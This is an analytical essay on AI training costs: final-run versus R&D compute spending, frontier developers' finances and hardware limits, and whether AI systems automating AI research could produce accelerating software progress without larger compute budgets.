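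Epoch AI then estimated the cost of the final training run for each model that OpenAI released or announced between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These ranges give a cost between $130 million and nearly $1.2 billion, with a middle value of about $390 million. All the final runs together cost roughly $500 million, a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute. The rest went to trial runs, artificially generated training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

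Two Chinese companies disclosed similar spending when they sold shares in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared them with OpenAI. The last column below follows from their percentages:

| Company | Yearly spending on research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Total for each dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
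| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $10.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $8.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $4.40 |

So a developer that budgeted only for the final run would need four to ten times that budget for compute alone. But not all of that spending belongs to a single model, because one year's experiments help with several models, including later ones.

A follower might be able to skip many experiments by learning what worked for the leaders. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits this idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12% if the training runs for one family of video models are excluded. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the matter. Their percentages measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so experiments probably account for a smaller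 share of the computation than of the spending.

Staff and data costs are harder to separate. Anthropic's operating costs were about $17 billion in the first half of 2026, including $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure. Another $3.2 billion went to sales, marketing and partnerships, mostly as fees to partners such as cloud companies that resell Claude. The remaining amount, roughly $5 billion, covered salaries, stock-based pay, data and everything else, and was a little over half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure.

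### Why did GPT-5 need less training compute than GPT-4.5?

GPT-5 is the best counterexample to the idea that each generation takes more compute to train. Each earlier GPT generation had been about 100 times larger than the one before, and Transformer notes that continuing the trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining. OpenAI probably used less than it had for GPT-4.5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the reduction to reasoning training. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to make post-training so much more effective that a model could perform equally well with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the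 same result by spending only $20 million on pretraining and the same amount on post-training. The exact saving depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 and built an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the experiment compute and the training tasks. Every experiment costs more on a larger model, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI isn't sure how much this influenced the decision.

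Developers could make this large saving only once. Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months. Further increases would then add heavily to the total cost of training. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need much more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. It acknowledged that a shortage of good text or training tasks might prevent this.

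OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later but has not disclosed its training compute, and no outside estimate seems to be available. The same is true of other closed models from 2026. Even a disclosed figure might not settle how much compute a model took to train. If a developer uses a large model to write training text for a smaller one, people can reasonably disagree about whether the smaller model's total should include the large model's compute.

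A better method can make the final training run cheaper for frontier developers as well as followers, as it did with GPT-5. Yet OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so it probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments. Those totals are uncertain because they come from press reports of the company's projections. But they match Amodei's prediction at the start of 2025, since OpenAI raised its budget even though its training run got cheaper.

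### Do the richest developers still have to worry about money?

Premise 5 of the argument that cost will stop mattering is that the money available to developers grows faster than the remaining cost. The best support for it is Anthropic's cash. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. In November it sold another $81.3 billion of shares, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and received about $79.4 billion of the proceeds. A developer with that much unspent money doesn't need to wait for investors before starting its next training run.

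Anthropic's revenue also grew faster than its compute and infrastructure costs for more than a year. Those costs fell from 251% of revenue in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the third quarter, they rose to 58% of revenue. Revenue grew by 47% that quarter, so the costs grew by about 77%.

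One quarter is too short to establish a trend, and unusually expensive compute explains part of the rise. But by November, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace. Its savings could cover that year's payments, and probably the next year's, even if revenue stopped. After that, the company depends on continued growth. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals alone will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the hardware.

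Amodei has described this danger. A developer has to order compute years before it knows what its customers will want. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) quotes him as saying that a company that planned for tenfold yearly growth and got fivefold would go bankrupt. Outside money may also become scarcer. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) describes a global sell-off in technology shares in October, as borrowing became more expensive and investors began to doubt that spending on data centers would pay off quickly. Anthropic was still able to raise money after the sell-off, and its shares rose 34% on their first day of trading.

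Premise 5 is therefore true of Anthropic at the moment. But the company's wealth depends on investors believing that its revenue will keep growing very quickly, and we can infer little from the premise about developers that can't attract such investors.

### When chips or power run short

If the richest developers have enough money, something else must limit how fast they can train better models. The usual candidates are chips, the memory they need, and electricity. Anthropic states in its filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", with more customer demand than it could serve.

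Money and chips aren't independent limits, though, because in a shortage a richer company can pay more to get some of the compute it lacks. Budgets therefore still help determine who can train the next model. In the third quarter, Anthropic used about $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The company says this compute costs significantly more than capacity ordered years ahead, and that this was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss that quarter. It also warns investors that it competes for chips with companies that have much greater financial resources (quoted in Financial Express, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*).

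The same applies to power. Observer cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic agreed in September to a $3.4 billion deal for gas-fired generators. Reuters could not verify the report. If it is right, the company is paying extra to avoid waiting for electricity from elsewhere.

Spending takes longer to increase the total supply of chips. Most of the world's capacity to make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, and Anthropic does not expect new factories elsewhere to change this significantly in the foreseeable future. One developer can outbid another for the existing supply, but if all of them bid more, prices rise faster than output.

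For a while, the leading developers can grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most of it probably goes to other uses. As an illustration, if the leaders had a third of the supply, and their needs tripled each year while the total doubled, they would use all of it in less than three years. For them to keep growing at the same rate after that, the world would have to build data centers faster. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and thinks that a further acceleration would require dramatic changes in the economy. Whole countries, as well as companies, would then have to consider the cost of the next generation.

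### When developers choose to wait

Developers may also slow down for safety reasons. Amodei called for slower progress in September 2026, and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. More money would not have removed those concerns immediately, so something other than cost clearly limited the pace of development in this case.

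The length of such delays is harder to predict. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that, after the share sale, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that new systems were safe, whatever the commercial pressure. But Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the company wanted the rest of the industry to slow down with it and would not slow down alone, beyond admitting outside evaluators.

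Anthropic's finances suggest that competition keeps pushing spending up. Its payments due over the next year average nearly $6 billion a month, and many of its contracts require payment whether or not it uses the chips. During a short pause in training, it could use the chips to serve customers who are already waiting, so it might lose little. A long pause would be much more expensive if rivals kept going, because customers quickly move to new models. If every leading developer paused together, Anthropic's older models would keep their value for longer.

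## Could AI systems that do AI research remove the cost limit?

Premise 2 is too strong partly because people need large compute budgets to find better training methods. But AI systems may take over much of this work, since it relies heavily on programming and mathematics. A model good at both could improve the training methods. The next model would then be better without costing more, and could improve the methods again, with each round using the same chips.

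Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that once AI systems can do all AI research, software progress could plausibly get faster and faster even if the amount of hardware stayed the same. They call this a software intelligence explosion. If it happened, a developer could reach new capabilities, as well as reproduce old ones, without raising its budget.

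*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that a machine able to design better machines wouldn't necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. I. J. Good had written in 1965 that such a machine would "unquestionably" lead to one.

### How research can speed itself up or fade

Economists measure this difficulty with the returns to research effort, r. If doubling all the research ever done on AI software doubles the software's efficiency, r is 1. If efficiency quadruples, r is 2. In general, doubling the research multiplies efficiency by 2^r.

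Suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But to double efficiency again, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. With twice as many researchers, the time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2

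If r is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much work, and twice as many researchers need twice as long to do it. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first one takes 12:

| Doubling of efficiency | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 24 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 48 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 96 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 192 |

When r is 2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about 41 months. That can't happen, so something the formula leaves out would have to slow the process. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) notes that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish.

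AI systems that do research could still be very useful if r were below 1. Progress might jump when many of them started work, but it would then slow down unless the developer bought more chips.

### Why estimates of r fall on both sides of 1

If software has improved at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of its efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research inputs, with both rates in logarithms. Tadepalli measures inputs by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. Software then has to improve more than 2.4-fold a year for r to exceed 1. Existing estimates of software progress fall on both sides of that figure:

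| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.5 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 |

Tadepalli's own estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If 1.07 is right, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the last. He also lists published central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. The range for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, but the ranges for chess and vision include 1.

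The estimate for language models comes from Ho and Whitfill, who used the number of published papers to measure research effort. They warn that this misses ideas borrowed from other fields. The Transformer, for example, uses a type of connection between layers that came from computer vision. Their alternative measure, based on OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute, implies an r of about 0.96. But OpenAI also learns from academic research, where Ho and Whitfill think inputs have grown more slowly. Including academia would lower the growth rate of inputs and so raise r.

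Evidence of faster software progress would also raise estimates of r. Anson Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks that many estimates are too low because they assume a threefold yearly improvement, when the true rate is probably closer to tenfold. Since r compares logarithms, moving from threefold to tenfold would roughly double it. But Ho isn't sure the tenfold rate applied before the recent growth in post-training, and an older rate may be the right one to compare with older research inputs.

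Some of the measured progress, however, came from larger training runs rather than from research. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, these rates give an r of 1.1 for the largest models and 0.5 for small ones. If training runs stopped growing, the lower figure would probably be the better estimate.

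In an extreme version of this problem, a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving A any further achieves nothing until the developer buys more compute.

Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason for optimism. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their growing compute gave them little reason to look for others. AI systems doing research with a fixed stock of chips might look for ways to get more out of small training runs, as some university laboratories already do. Ho suspects that large gains of this kind are hard to find, since people haven't already found them. He is less sure about data, because AI systems might be able to keep building better training tasks without larger models. After studying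 the evidence, he thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before. He gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which software becomes 100,000 times as efficient within a year.

### When AI can do only part of the research

Most estimates of r assume that AI has taken over all the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and finds that AI's efficiency at the tasks it can already do and the number of tasks it can do both have to increase quickly enough.

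If AI became more efficient but couldn't do more kinds of tasks, the tasks left to people would limit progress. Suppose AI does 90% of the research almost instantly, but people still take as long as before to do the other 10%. If all the tasks are necessary and nothing can substitute for the human part, research becomes at most ten times as fast. If AI could do more kinds of tasks but became no more efficient, the developer would have to spread the same chips over more work.

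Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, to estimate how quickly AI is taking over tasks. He calculates that each time this length doubles, AI can take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. This appears to be more than fast enough, so efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle.

In his simulations, progress kept accelerating in 49% of cases. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because he chose the cases to cover the range of published evidence. Progress kept accelerating in 85% of the fifth of cases with the fastest efficiency gains, but in none of the fifth with the slowest. The model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so even the fast cases show only what would happen if neither held back progress.

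### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

A promising training method proposed by an AI researcher still needs testing. A developer could make rapid progress with the compute it already has for experiments if good judgment can replace most tests. But if every advance needs a large experiment, extra AI researchers will have to wait for chips to run their experiments on.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out whether researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, based on the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much a company shifts from researchers to compute when researchers become relatively more expensive. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute and the company uses 2% more compute per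 employee, the elasticity is 2. If the elasticity is above 1, a shortage of compute need not stop progress, because researchers can substitute for it. If it is below 1, the amount of compute limits how much any number of researchers can achieve.

Whitfill and Wu's estimate depended on how they measured compute. When they used raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, so researchers and compute seemed easy to substitute for each other. But larger models also need larger experiments. When they instead counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford, the elasticity was -0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that additional researchers are useless without additional experiments.

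The estimates differ because compute got much cheaper while experiments near the frontier got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute throughout this period. This looks like a shift toward the cheaper input when measured in raw compute, but like continued reliance on the more expensive input when measured in experiments.

Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they had to guess some of the wages and chips. They also assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter much, but they acknowledge that if it changed over time, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong. In one alternative analysis, calculating compute prices differently reduced the 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold of 1, although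 they describe both results as holding up in every alternative they tried. So the evidence that researchers can substitute for compute is weaker than the main estimate suggests.

Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also make experiments more efficient, so the same number of chips could run more of them. This is true if the experiments use models of a fixed capability, such as last year's. But if the developer uses its better software to train a more capable model on the same chips, a full-size experiment at the frontier takes as many chips as before.

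Davidson also argues that researchers can learn from smaller experiments. Josephson, writing for Epoch AI, reports Davidson's point that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though developers worldwide now carry out fewer training runs at the largest scale. Josephson thinks this is fair but expects progress to depend on how easily AI systems can find the rare methods that work best at large scale. DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a developer can do with limited compute. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. But according to Josephson, the most important methods DeepSeek used depend on scale.

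### How strong would the bottleneck have to be?

Ho and Whitfill considered a middle case, in which more researchers always help but can't fully make up for a lack of compute. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute. If compute stops growing, only the other third of the inputs can grow, so the effective r falls by two-thirds. For language models, it falls from their estimate of 1.89 to 0.63, and progress fades. With their figures for OpenAI's research inputs, even a tenfold yearly improvement in software would give an effective r of only about 0.67.

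Software progress might still speed up greatly even if compute is a bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a formula in which compute and research labor are moderately hard to substitute for each other. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by at most about 30 times, which would fit a year of progress at today's rate into about 12 days. Whether that pace could last would depend on how quickly new ideas became harder to find.

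The choice of formula matters so much that Ho and Whitfill want researchers to run experiments instead of fitting more curves to old data. Researchers could randomly assign compute budgets to research groups and see how much the groups with less compute achieve, or test how often methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where their article was shared, doubted that this was the right approach and suggested studying the obstacles to automating real research tasks, such as models' difficulty in learning from new experience.

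The experiments could also be expensive. Ho and Whitfill admit that only a few companies could test new methods at the scale of the leading models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could save money by using AI agents instead of people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

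### A million researchers can't always work at once

In standard models of research, adding researchers always helps, even if each doubling helps less than people would hope. Trammell (July 2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that there must be a limit to how much adding researchers can help at any given time. If two teams invent the same algorithm, the second invention adds almost nothing. And if an experiment depends on the results of an earlier one, extra researchers can't start it before those results are in.

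Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them, test them and probably repeat the process. A good simulator might let them test many ideas at once, but someone would have to build it first. In AI research, more chips let a developer run more experiments at the same time, but a long training run still has to complete its steps in order.

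Automated researchers could start with the same knowledge and share their code and experiment records immediately, so replacing human teams with them might sharply increase the number of researchers who could usefully work together. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

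In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed resources, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one, because the outcome also depends on how quickly researchers find better ways to divide and coordinate their work. If these methods improve as fast as the number of AI researchers grows, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If they improve more slowly than that but faster than AI software, progress accelerates more slowly. If they improve more slowly than AI software, automation may make progress faster without making it keep accelerating.

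Nobody has measured this limit well. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, to see when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. His argument doesn't apply to every way AI could speed up research, since each AI researcher might also become more intelligent.

### What AI has contributed so far

AI systems already do useful research on AI. Whitfill and Wu mention AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%. Anthropic has reported much larger gains on a test in which its models make training code run faster. The speedup rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

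That doesn't mean AI made Anthropic's own training 52 times cheaper, because the speedup on such a test depends partly on how inefficient the original code is. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. And if AI improves only some parts of the process, the other parts soon make up most of the cost. If half the cost of a training run comes from work that AI makes 52 times faster, and half from work it can't improve, the run still costs just over half as much as before.

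Cunningham and colleagues collect other signs that AI is contributing more:

- Anthropic's engineers added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in an Anthropic comparison from April 2026. For models released in 2025, the figure was 50%.
- OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

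These figures come from the companies themselves, and writing more code doesn't necessarily produce more discoveries. Models still do poorly on complex debugging problems, though they generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem. Even on optimization problems, the agents in METR's NanoGPT tests soon ran out of easy improvements.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

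In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated how much AI would have to increase research effort for progress to sustain itself. They measured capability on Epoch AI's index, where each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and assumed that software efficiency and research inputs both grow threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. Under these assumptions, each 4.5-point gain would have to roughly double research effort, which is an increase of about 15% per point.

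Anthropic's employees estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but used it as an upper figure. Claude models had gained 16 points on the index since early 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4-fold to twofold, which would be about 2% to 4% per point.

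The conclusion depends heavily on r. If software improves tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research inputs grow threefold, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure. But the 9% figure measures how much faster people work, and total research effort rises by less than that when experiments are also a limit. Cunningham and colleagues are probably right that the loop isn't self-sustaining yet, but their calculation gives little reason to be confident that it will stay that way. They think each new model now adds more to research productivity than earlier models did.

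Anthropic's experience fits this so far. In September 2026, it reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its AI development. Its compute budget was growing quickly at the time, so even a doubling wouldn't have shown that AI could speed up progress on a fixed budget.

Rising budgets are part of a different loop, in which better models earn more money and the developer spends it on more chips. This loop is already operating, and Cunningham and colleagues think it could accelerate progress even if the research loop did not. But it works only because the developer can spend more, so it doesn't support the claim that cost will stop mattering.

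Programming and mathematics could be the first fields to accelerate, because automatic checks make it easier for AI systems to improve at them. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term than acceleration across all kinds of work. This narrower acceleration would be enough for the argument about cost, but only if the improvements extended beyond benchmarks to hard research problems and large software projects.

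### What would show that the loop works without more compute?

A convincing test would hold constant everything the developer buys. The developer would set aside a fixed stock of chips for training, experiments and running the AI systems that do research. It would keep the same human staff, buy no new data and avoid training on the outputs of other companies' models. It would then measure how long each doubling of software efficiency took.

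One fast doubling wouldn't be enough, because the AI systems might only have found easy improvements that people had missed. Several doublings in a row would each have to take less time than the last, for example 12 months, then 10, then 8. The new models would also have to do things that no earlier model could, such as solving open problems in mathematics. Otherwise, the laboratory might only be finding cheaper ways to reproduce old capabilities.

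Nobody appears to have published a test like this. To run one, a leading company would have to stop expanding part of its research for a year or more while its rivals kept growing. Less direct evidence would still help, and Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to disclose the training compute of recent models and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

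Budgets would still affect the pace of progress even if the test succeeded. If AI systems do the research, a developer with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many of these systems. In the simple model behind the first table, that developer would complete every doubling in a tenth of the time. Limits on parallel work would reduce this advantage, perhaps by a lot, but the richer developer would probably still reach each new capability first.
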